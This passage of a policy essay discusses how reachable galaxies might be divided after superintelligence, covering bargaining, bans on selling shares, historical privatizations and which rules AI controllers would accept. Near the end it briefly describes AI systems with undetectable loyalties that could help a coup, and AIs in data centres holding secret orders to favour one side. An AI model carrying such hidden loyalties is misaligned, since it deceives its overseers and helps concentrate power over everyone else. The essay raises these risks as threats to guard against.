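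An unequal division leaves the smaller owner worse off, even with trade. Suppose Sam has a thousand galaxies and Priya has one. Each galaxy Sam changes into a mixed society becomes a tenth less valuable to him. The most Priya can offer in return is to devote her only galaxy to freedom, which is worth one galaxy to him. He would therefore change at most ten of his galaxies, which would be worth nine galaxies of bliss to her. If they had divided the 1,001 galaxies equally, she would have had about 500 without trading.

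People with similar values may gain even less from bargaining. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship. Neither can offer the other much, whereas Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment, could make a good bargain with either.

Large groups can do better if their members also share a goal. *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing societies, which everyone values a thousandth as much as their own simulations. Acting alone, each chooses the simulations. If all switch to flourishing societies, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, which makes them a thousand times better off.

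The gain from a general switch depends on how evenly people hold the galaxies. If someone owns a fraction *f* of them, keeping everything for simulations is worth *f* to that person, and a general switch is worth 1/1000. Anyone who owns more than a thousandth of the galaxies would refuse to switch. An owner of 1% would lose nine tenths of the value of their share, and a sole owner would fill the whole universe with simulations. So inequality could greatly change what people do with the galaxies even if everyone were rich.

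The result depends on the kind of values people have. If people's personal wants can be fully satisfied, a sole owner might spend more on the shared goal than many owners would, because only one person's wants have to be satisfied first. If people always spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goals, the distribution makes no difference. Cooperation is also hard to organize, because each owner would like to keep their own simulations while the others switch to the shared goal. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this and prefers governments that tax people to fund the goals those people vote for.

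Votes and bargains can also destroy value. A majority might ban something that a minority values highly, even if the majority doesn't care about it. Someone who is indifferent to animals could threaten to torture them unless people who love animals handed over their galaxies. Forethought warns that if terrible suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the gains from trade. And if only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them would bargain for the best uses of the galaxies.

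Distance makes some agreements hard to enforce. In *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to run blissful minds for Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy, while Andy runs copies of Earl. Earl may be unable to tell from so far away what Andy's computers are doing. If Andy cheats, Earl could keep his side of the bargain for two million years before the news reaches him. The AIs that Forethought proposes sending with every probe could also enforce such contracts. Nora and Hugh could avoid the problem by swapping titles before any probe leaves, since neither would then need the other to keep a promise.

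## Whether shares may be sold, and how much to allot at once

Nora and Hugh both gained by swapping distant galaxies for nearby stars. But if people can also sell their shares for money, an equal division could end with a few rich buyers owning most of the universe. The epilogue of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026, accepts that risk by spreading claims to space widely and then letting people trade them. A critic reports that the rich end up in control because holders can exchange their claims for assets on Earth, and that the epilogue acknowledges this.

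### Tickets for stars and galaxies

In AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligent AIs help governments plan the settlement of space after 2040. Commenters on the project's announcement mention delegates who negotiate a "cosmic treaty" and tickets that give each person, on average, a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. To protect what people win, the team's supplement on space governance suggests putting AI enforcers on every probe, an idea that Forethought later developed into a longer proposal. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept the details out of the main text because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find talk of galaxy auctions too weird.

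Opper's *Suppose you are in this hypothetical future situation*, a debate between six chatbots, shows how such tickets might work, although it never mentions AI 2040. Each of ten billion people gets one chance in ten billion of winning each star in the Milky Way and each distant galaxy. With 250 billion stars and 20 billion galaxies, the average person wins 25 stars and two galaxies. But luck would make the results unequal. If each galaxy has its own draw, the chance that a given person wins none is

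$$\left(1-10^{-10}\right)^{2\times 10^{10}} \approx e^{-2} \approx 14\%.$$

About 1.4 billion people would therefore get no galaxy, while about 5% would get five or more. People who dislike that gamble could pool their tickets before the draw and divide the winnings, unless the rules banned all transfers.

### Why people might want to sell, and regret it

The main argument for allowing sales is that people want different things. Someone who never plans to leave Earth may prefer a house by the sea to two galaxies. Someone who wins 25 stars scattered across the Milky Way may want to exchange them for a few close together. In Opper's debate, four chatbots preferred to keep a broad spread of tickets and pool at least some of them, while two preferred to trade most of theirs for one or a few nearby systems. All six plans need some way to transfer claims, though the chatbots' choices aren't evidence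 of what people would do.

The main argument against allowing sales is that early sellers can't know what they are giving up. One of the chatbots, DeepSeek V4 Pro, called the whole portfolio "virtually worthless" until others pointed out that the expected winnings included dozens of stars. People could easily make the same mistake, and they couldn't undo it, because nobody can make more galaxies.

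Sales also affect people who keep their shares. If one buyer collects a million galaxies, the neighbours have to live with the power that gives him, though they never agreed to it. The prospect of sales could do harm even before AGI. If money made now can buy galaxies afterwards, people have a reason to make as much as possible and to oppose safety measures that delay their profits. The critic notes that the supplement identifies a similar danger, since people who expect resources to be divided by bargaining power will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position.

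### What a galaxy would cost

The AI researcher Thomas Kwa has estimated what an average galaxy would fetch at auction. His answer is the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today, though he calls it a weakly held guess. It rests on these assumptions:

1. The world has about $500 trillion in assets, of which about $260 trillion is investable.
2. If the 20 billion reachable galaxies were together worth as much as all those assets, each would cost $25,000. If they were worth as much as the investable part, each would cost $13,000.
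3. If they sold for less than about 1% of world assets, or $250 each, whoever was in power a thousand years later would call the auction unfair. They would then reverse the sales or shoot down the owners' probes.
4. Some people would value a galaxy ten billion light years away almost as much as a near one, and others would give up hardly anything on Earth for either. The price should therefore fall somewhere in between.

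Kwa says the estimate would fail if most people couldn't invest in assets that grow as fast as the economy. His critics doubt that most people could. One replied that long-term wealth needs constant attention and tends to pass to the people managing it, or to revolutionaries. Another argued that capital earns so much today because production needs it, which may stop being true once a small machine can build almost anything. In that case, $250 invested now might not keep its value relative to galaxies.

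The lower limit is the weakest part of the estimate. If buyers expect a future government to cancel cheap purchases, they will offer less. Kwa partly recognizes this in a later comment, saying that a price below $250 would mean either that almost nobody wants galaxies or that buyers expect the sales to be undone. Doubts about whether property will survive superintelligence, like those in *on owning galaxies*, would lower the price further.

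UmamiCuboid, the forum user who worried about fundamentalists settling space, doubts that rich people could buy out more than a small minority of ticket holders. There may not be enough money on Earth, and many people would want to keep their tickets, some because they would like the inhabitants of their own galaxy to worship them.

Whether this is right depends on the price. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. If they spent it all on galaxies, the result would be:

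| Price of a galaxy | Part of all galaxies that $16 trillion could buy | What a person gets for 2.4 galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | all of them | $600 |
| $2,500 | 32% | $6,000 |
| $25,000 | 3.2% | $60,000 |
| $1 million | 0.08% | $2.4 million |

UmamiCuboid is right if most holders want a million dollars per galaxy. But people who care nothing about distant galaxies might accept almost any offer, and if enough of them sold early, a few buyers could take a large part of the universe at a low price. Buyers could also borrow against the galaxies they already owned, or promise sellers an income from nearby stars. Their present wealth therefore limits their purchases less than it seems to.

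### Vouchers in Russia and Czechoslovakia

The critic compares the epilogue's plan to the way Russia privatized its state companies. From October 1992, every Russian, including children, could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, or roughly $30, for a fee of 25 roubles. More than 140 million people did. They could use the voucher to bid for company shares, hand it to an investment fund or sell it for cash. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the programme, said that a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars.

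Within months the street price of a voucher had fallen to about 4,000 roubles, less than $10. It recovered to around $20 before the vouchers expired in mid-1994, but even at that price all of them together were worth only about $3 billion. By 1997 the stock market valued Russian companies at more than $100 billion, although the 1998 crash erased most of that value. People who sold had little chance of predicting any of this, since few companies had reliable accounts. Many families also needed the cash after prices rose about 26-fold in 1992 and wiped out their savings.

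Free sale of vouchers was only one reason ownership of Russian industry became so concentrated. Insiders would have ended up with much of it even if nobody had been able to sell a voucher. Most companies chose a plan that let their managers and workers buy 51% of the voting shares cheaply before outsiders could bid, and managers often bought out the workers afterwards. Some of the largest fortunes came from a separate 1995 scheme in which the government pledged stakes in valuable companies to banks in return for loans that it never repaid. Menatep, a bank controlled by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, got 78% of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million.

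Czechoslovakia restricted sales more. In its first round of privatization, in 1992, adults could buy 1,000 points for about a week's wages. They could bid the points for company shares but couldn't sell them. Officials changed the share prices between rounds of bidding to match demand, much as the auctioneer did for Ruth, Omar and Lena. About 8.5 million people took part, and the Czech Republic held another round of privatization after the country split in 1993.

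But people could let an investment fund bid for them, and about 70% of the points in the 1992 round went to funds. The businessman Viktor Kožený promised investors in his funds at least ten times what they had paid for their points. Banks founded many of the other large funds, and the state still owned large stakes in the main banks. Some managers moved companies' assets into their own firms, which Czechs called tunnelling, and small shareholders had little power to stop them. A Czech court later tried Kožený in his absence and convicted him of fraud.

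The Czech case is more relevant to a ban on selling galaxies, because it shows that people can keep their property and still lose control of it. If everyone let the same fund decide where to send their probes, the fund's managers could shape how the universe is used without buying any of it. A ban on sales would therefore need rules about who may act for holders, and those rules would have to let holders dismiss a manager before launch.

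In other respects, galaxies are easier to handle than factories. A factory needs someone to run it straight away, but almost nothing is lost by leaving a galaxy empty for a while. People living on a large AI dividend would also be under less pressure to sell than Russians were in 1992. Astral Codex Ten's scenario includes trustworthy AI advisers, who could warn holders about a bad offer. But a galaxy's owner has to think billions of years ahead, whereas a Russian only had to guess what an oil company would be worth in a few years.

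### Limits on sale

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| free sale | people being stuck with shares they don't want | a few buyers may own most of space for good |
| waiting period | hasty sales | good trades have to wait |
| leases only | permanent loss of the title | distant holders can't collect rent |
| no transfers | buying up other people's shares | useful trades become impossible or illegal |
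| release in stages | one mistake deciding everything | holders must wait, and early winners may influence later rounds |

According to the critic, the supplement considers a waiting period before people can sell their shares but calls the idea somewhat paternalistic. Waiting 1,000 years would put only about 3,000 of the 20 billion galaxies out of reach. But a buyer could get around the waiting period by paying today for a promise to sell later, so courts would have to refuse to enforce such promises.

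When a temporary ban on sales ends, the results depend on the holders' circumstances. An American law of 1887 divided many Native reservations into individual plots and generally barred the owners from selling them for 25 years. Once this protection ended, sometimes early, the owners had to pay property tax, and many were poor or were defrauded. By 1934, about 27 million acres, two thirds of the allotted land, had left Native ownership.

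The 1971 settlement with Alaska Natives barred them from selling their corporate stock for 20 years. As the end approached, many feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land, so in 1988 Congress extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. The regional corporations have kept it. This suggests that a waiting period works better if holders can extend it together and don't badly need money when it ends.

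Leasing would let people earn something from a share without giving it up. It could work well near Earth, since a thousand-year lease of a star like the Sun would use only about a ten-millionth of its fuel. It makes little sense for a galaxy four billion light years away, because the lease would effectively be a sale. The tenant would need a lease of more than four billion years just to arrive, would have to pay the rent before leaving, and might return the galaxy with most of its fuel gone.

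The critic would go further and make shares inalienable, so holders couldn't transfer them at all. The ban would cover sales, loans secured on a share, and thousand-year leases. Similar bans already stop people in most countries from selling their organs and Americans from signing away their Social Security benefits. The critic thinks the case for a ban is strongest for resources that determine how long someone can live.

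The obvious drawback of banning sales is that Nora and Hugh could no longer make their swap. The critic expects nearly everyone to find some use for their share, even if they only mined it and sent the output home. That would work for nearby stars, but nothing sent from most of the reachable galaxies could ever arrive. Many holders would own galaxies they could neither use nor trade for something they wanted. They could still give their AIs any instructions they liked, so Hugh might secretly pay Nora to fill her galaxies with the minds he wants. Enforcing the ban would mean policing what people do with their own property.

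A narrower ban would avoid much of this. Rich people gain control by paying with assets on Earth, so a rule could let holders exchange space for other space but not for money. Nora and Hugh could then trade, while a billionaire would start with the same 2.4 galaxies as everyone else. Secret payments would remain a problem, because someone could disguise a sale as a very uneven swap. But AIs that recorded every transfer could look for such swaps, and that should be easier than watching how everyone uses their galaxies.

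Another possibility is to let people sell only part of their share. If each living person had to keep a tenth of a galaxy, or about ten billion stars, the parts that couldn't be sold would add up to about 4% of all galaxies. Anyone who sold the rest and regretted it would still have plenty. This addresses the worry about poverty, but buyers could still concentrate power by gaining control of the other 96%.

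### A tenth at a time

A ban on sale is meant to stop people from making a permanent mistake, while releasing the galaxies in stages would limit how much they could lose by making one. The critic reports that the supplement considers handing out a tenth of the resources at once, another tenth after a hundred years, another after a thousand, and so on. The first round would give each living person about a quarter of a galaxy. Someone who sold it too cheaply would get other chances, unlike a Russian who had sold a voucher. People could also improve the rules after seeing what went wrong. Forethought gives a related reason to delay launches. If people waited until technology was close to its limits, they would know better which dangers the AIs on the probes must guard against.

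This protection works only if nobody can sell shares in rounds that haven't happened yet. Otherwise a buyer could offer one payment for all ten rounds, and a seller could lose everything on the first day. Each round would also need safeguards against people copying themselves to collect more shares.

Early winners may try to change the rules for later rounds. This is most worrying in the solar system, where Forethought argues that a brief lead could become permanent superiority. Whoever bought up most of the sunlight in the first round might be powerful enough to cancel the second. It would be safer to hold back distant galaxies for later rounds, since they give nobody much power on Earth, and to limit sales most strictly for resources near the Sun.

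The timing of the later rounds also matters. If each tenth were released ten times as far in the future as the one before, the seventh would be released after ten million years, when only about 0.2% of the galaxies would have gone out of reach. But the ninth would be released after a billion years, when about a sixth of the galaxies would have gone out of reach.

The critic's own version releases space by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now, and a future competition or civic process would assign each further shell of the same thickness. The first sphere contains roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people, so most people would have to share a star or wait. The schedule also assigns the farthest galaxies last, although they go out of reach soonest. If one shell were released per century, allocation would take about 1.5 billion years to catch up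 with the shrinking limit of reachable space, and around a quarter of the galaxies would be lost. Releasing one per year would shorten this to about 17 million years and reduce the loss to 0.3%.

Shells that each held a tenth of the galaxies would work better. The nearest shell would extend to about 7.7 billion light years and contain two billion galaxies, enough to give everyone a worthwhile share at once. Allotting one shell every thousand years would take 9,000 years and lose only about 27,000 galaxies.

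## Which rules those who control AI would accept

Any rule for dividing space, such as a ban on selling galaxies, works only if the people who control the AI that builds the probes go along with it. They could carry out a fair division, refuse one, or take everything. Their choice depends largely on what they want and what they could get without an agreement.

### Who could carry out or block a division

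In late 2026, a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Their executives decide what the models may do, and their staff could refuse to build something they thought was wrong. But the companies also need chips, electricity and the tolerance of governments that could take them over.

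The US government has used its power over chips more forcefully than its power over AI models. In November it began to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempted companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The government's review of new models before release is voluntary, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the review framework.

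A few smaller countries have something like a veto. Forethought notes that essential parts of the chip supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Chip factories and the machines that print circuits take a long time to build, so these countries would have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI. Alexander is more skeptical of their power, and on Astral Codex Ten he describes the chip makers outside the United States and China as being in client states "kept on very short leashes". Whatever power these countries have would fade once AI could build chip factories elsewhere.

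Most countries other than the United States and China can't block a rule for dividing space. In the AI 2040 scenario, they join a deal between the two as observers with almost no voting power, and receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI; if so, even India's share would be a gift.

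### What they have promised so far

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads or presidents of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord calls for each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. No court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method.

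None of these four commitments covers space or who gets the gains from AI, so a company that kept every promise in the accord could still claim a galaxy for its shareholders. No Chinese company signed the accord.

The two governments have agreed on little more. They planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US treasury secretary said Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. But in the same week Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of superintelligence and wouldn't allow it, according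 to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A treaty limiting which galaxies AI companies could settle would probably meet the same objection.

Some companies have offered to share wealth with the public, but these offers, like earlier windfall pledges, don't give anyone a claim to a star. In October Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit if its shareholders approved. If the company were worth $2 trillion, a figure that Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) calls possible but uncertain, the shares would be worth about $12 per living person. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic's board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value, but doesn't have to. An accounting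 professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* described the announcement as more an intention to act in the future than an act now. Elon Musk replied to Anthropic by promising a SpaceX share to every child in America, worth about $11 billion in all.

### Bargaining from a disagreement point

A party's disagreement point is what it would get if no agreement were reached, and it has no selfish reason to accept less. Suppose a leading AI project could settle 60% of the reachable galaxies alone, or all of them with chips from a supplier. The supplier could settle none alone. Both have linear values, so each wants as many galaxies as possible.

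In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points. If the project gets a fraction *x*, that product is

$$(x-0.6)\,\bigl((1-x)-0\bigr),$$

which is largest at *x* = 0.8. The project gets 80% and the supplier 20%. Agreement saves the 40% that they would otherwise lose, and each gets half of the saving. The supplier ends up with four billion galaxies because the project needs its chips, whether or not it deserves them. If the project could settle everything alone, the supplier would get nothing.

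Now suppose that a controller of AI could fight for everything with an even chance of winning. With linear values, half of the galaxies for certain is exactly as good as the gamble, so the controller demands at least half. With satiable values, a much smaller share could be enough. Let the value of a fraction *x* be

$$u(x)=\frac{x}{x+0.001}.$$

This formula gives a satisfaction of 0.5 out of 1 for owning 0.1% of the galaxies, or about 20 million. Owning all of them gives 0.999, so an even chance of owning them all is worth 0.4995, practically the same as a guaranteed 0.1%. If the controller would win everything with probability *p*, the smallest guaranteed share it should accept is 0.001*p*/(1.001 − *p*).

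| Chance of winning everything | Least share with linear values | Least share with satiable values |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

These are minimums, and a controller could bargain for more. If a satiable controller and the rest of the world each have a 50% chance of winning, and the rest of the world has linear values, the Nash bargaining solution gives the controller about 3% of the resources.

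Forethought argues that the United States should want to share because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. That is true for satiable values. With linear values the two are equally good, so the argument holds only if conflict would be destructive. If fighting had a 10% chance of destroying everything, the United States' chance of getting the whole pie would fall from 80% to 72%, and it would have a reason to settle for a 75% share.

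The model also assumes that the parties agree about their chances. If two rivals with linear values each believe they have an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 80% of the resources, and no deal is possible. Rivals with satiable values could be just as overconfident and still agree easily, since each needs only 0.4%. But a controller with satiable values would gain by pretending to have linear ones. A controller may also have both kinds of values, and a weak wish to shape the universe can dominate once its personal wants are met.

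The model covers only parties that can block a deal. It leaves out the conscience of the people in charge, pressure from voters and staff, and any AI with goals of its own. It also treats a company or a country as one person and assumes that everyone keeps their promises. Most people alive would get almost nothing if there were no deal, and they would get a share under a deal only if someone with power needed, represented or cared about them.

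### How each rule would fare

First possession is roughly what would happen without an agreement. The strongest parties would therefore accept another rule only if it gave them at least as much as they expect to get from a race to claim resources.

| Rule | Who would lose by it | Who could block it | How hard it is to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal shares for everyone alive | AI companies' owners and staff | leading companies and their governments | moderate: the list of people and the value of each lot |
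| head count on a past date | the same people, and anyone born later | the same parties | easier, once the list is final |
| repeated head count | people without the chips to run new minds | governments that expect others to multiply faster | very hard: which minds count |
| first possession | whoever expects to launch late | rivals who can attack before launch | easy near Earth, slow far away |
| extra shares for builders | everyone else, and builders who rank low | governments and any essential builder left out | very hard: who contributed what |
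| present property | people without capital | governments, including China's | easy for share registers, hard for who controls the AI |
| company pledges | shareholders | directors and shareholders | easy for payments, harder for hidden holdings |

Whether those who control AI would accept equal shares for everyone depends on whose interests they bargain for. Americans are about 4% of the world's people and Chinese about 17%. A government with satiable values and an 80% chance of taking everything would need only 0.4% to accept a deal, so either government could accept equal shares for its citizens. But 5,000 people at an AI company would together get about 12,000 galaxies, or 0.00006% of the total. That is far below the 0.1% the company would demand even with only a 50% chance of taking everything.

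A small bonus could close that gap. If five controllers each got an extra 0.1% and everyone then shared the rest equally, an ordinary person's share would fall from 2.44 galaxies to 2.43. The bonus might be unnecessary if a company's founder would be half satisfied with a single galaxy, rather than with 0.1% of everything. She would then accept an ordinary equal share as long as her chance of taking everything was below about 71%.

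Giving everyone an equal share, with the head count repeated over time, might appeal to those who control AI more than its egalitarian look suggests, because whoever owns the most chips could create the most digital minds to be counted. They would have less to gain from a count on a past date. Dividing space according to present property would suit owners of American AI companies, but China's government has no reason to accept a division based on who owns those companies. Company pledges are the easiest rule to adopt because they need the fewest people to agree, but they bind only the companies that make them.

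People have little reason to follow a rule if they can't check that others are following it. AI Futures Project has worked out how the United States and China could audit each other's data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that sales records and the size of data centres would reveal 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country training AI on the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Even counting every chip wouldn't show whether an AI in an approved data centre had secret orders to favour one side when it assigned the galaxies, so inspectors would also have to examine the AI itself. AIs on the departing probes would have to enforce any agreement, as Forethought proposes, because nobody on Earth could.

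### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Agreement should be easiest while several parties have a real chance of leading. Two equal rivals with linear values lose nothing by agreeing to split the galaxies evenly, and both gain if the agreement prevents a war. Once one of them has a 90% chance of winning, it wants 90% of the galaxies. Satiable values delay this demand for a larger share but don't prevent it, as the last rows of the bargaining table show.

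A modest difference in growth would change the odds of winning a conflict. In Alexander's example, one economy grows by 150% a year and the other by 100%. If they start equal, the first is about nine times as large after ten years. If each side's chance of winning were proportional to the size of its economy, the first side's chance would rise from 50% to about 90%.

The leader would then be tempted to break its promise. Under an even split, a leader with linear values has 50% and could fight for an expected 90%. But with satiable values, half of the galaxies scores 0.998, while a 90% chance of everything scores only 0.899. A leader with satiable values would therefore keep the promise even if nobody enforced it. But nobody can be sure at the time of signing which kind of leader they will face.

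Arms control agreements show how long such promises might last. Alexander notes that START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades before the war in Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023. It expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The détente between the United States and China is also fragile, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip restrictions to test it.

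One solution is to stop anyone from pulling ahead in AI. In AI Futures Project's AI 2040 scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China hadn't intervened. The two governments limit how capable AI may become and raise the limit for both countries at the same time. China is behind, so it has a reason to accept a deal that keeps the two countries level. The United States accepts because it fears losing control of AI. Around 2040, both governments give the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons to AIs they trust, so that a later president couldn't simply abandon the deal.

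Forethought considers a different bargain, in which China lets the United States go ahead alone in return for a share of the benefits and respect for its sovereignty. China would avoid the risk of losing a race outright. But what China could get without a deal would worsen every month, so by the time the United States was due to share the benefits, China might be unable to make it do so. China would have to make the promise enforceable beforehand, perhaps by keeping some control over the chips or checking the AI's instructions.

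Forethought also recommends commitments that expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. The founders of Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, signed interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. This helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. For galaxies, the terms of expiry would matter a great deal, because if a ban on launches simply lapsed after 20 years, the leader could wait and then take everything. The weaker parties would keep their veto if the ban continued until all parties agreed on a replacement.

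### Competition for position

AI 2040's supplement on space governance warns that if people expect power to determine their shares of space resources, they have a reason to seek power instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

The Nash solution shows how strong this incentive could be. If two parties with linear values could secure fractions *d*₁ and *d*₂ alone, the first gets

$$x_1=\frac{1+d_1-d_2}{2}.$$

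If the first party makes enough progress to raise *d*₁ by one percentage point, it gains half a point, or 100 million galaxies. It gains just as much by sabotaging its rival enough to lower *d*₂ by one point.

Suppose the same effort could instead reduce the chance of a disaster that destroys everything by one percentage point. If survival is otherwise almost certain, a party that expects 20% of the galaxies gains only 40 million on average, less than it would gain from more bargaining power. A party that expects 80% gains 160 million and would do better to work on safety. With ten equal parties, each gains 180 million galaxies from an extra point of bargaining power but only 20 million from the safety work. If they had already fixed their shares at a tenth each, none would gain anything from more bargaining power, but each would still gain 20 million from safety.

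One objection is that nobody will adopt a rule that ignores power. A company that expects to win 80% of the universe can refuse to sign a treaty that gives each of its staff 2.4 galaxies, and the signatories may be unable to stop it. If only weak parties sign, the treaty doesn't reduce competition among the strong ones.

I think both arguments are right, which favours rewarding the power people already have but not any they gain later. For example, a treaty signed in 2027 could base each party's bonus on the chips it controlled in 2026, so that building another data centre wouldn't increase it. This would reward whoever happened to be ahead in 2026, which is hard to defend except as a way to keep the peace. It would also fail if the parties expected to renegotiate, because each would keep building up its strength for the next negotiation.

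### One leader or a negotiated division

A single leader could avoid some of these problems. Forethought points out that a country or coalition well ahead of everyone else could slow down at the most dangerous moment without losing its lead. For example, it could keep humans involved in AI research or choose not to pool its companies' chips for a larger training run.

A leader that can take everything without help has no selfish reason to share. Forethought thinks a project that controls superintelligence could gradually become something like a world government, because the project's governing board would decide what the AI does when its instructions are unclear. Even a democracy might turn autocratic once it no longer needs its citizens as workers or soldiers.

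A small group could also seize power inside the leading country. Forethought summarizes research by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how AI could make coups easier. AI systems might obey one leader instead of an institution, or have loyalties that nobody can detect. A few people might also have sole access to AI that excels at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Possible safeguards include buying military AI from several suppliers and training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. If these failed, people who never agreed to the country's promises about galaxies would decide whether to keep them.

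A negotiated division would keep several parties strong enough to object. Forethought suggests that many countries develop AGI in a single project, or at least that a coalition of democracies that balance one another does so. It considers a joint project with China extremely unlikely in the current political climate, but notes that Egypt and Israel became strategic partners after several wars. A joint project with no rivals could be as dangerous as a country with none, so its board would still need checks.

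Negotiation also has drawbacks, since each additional party can delay a decision or threaten to leave, and a long dispute gives someone time to break away and race. I still think negotiation is better for dividing space, because a party that the others need when the shares are assigned can insist that they keep their promises.

However, the result would be only as inclusive as the list of negotiators. The United States and China have about 21% of the world's people. If they divided everything between themselves, the agreement could be stable and still leave the other 79% with nothing. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could demand a wider division while AI still depends on their factories and machines, but they would have to ask for shares for others as well as for themselves.
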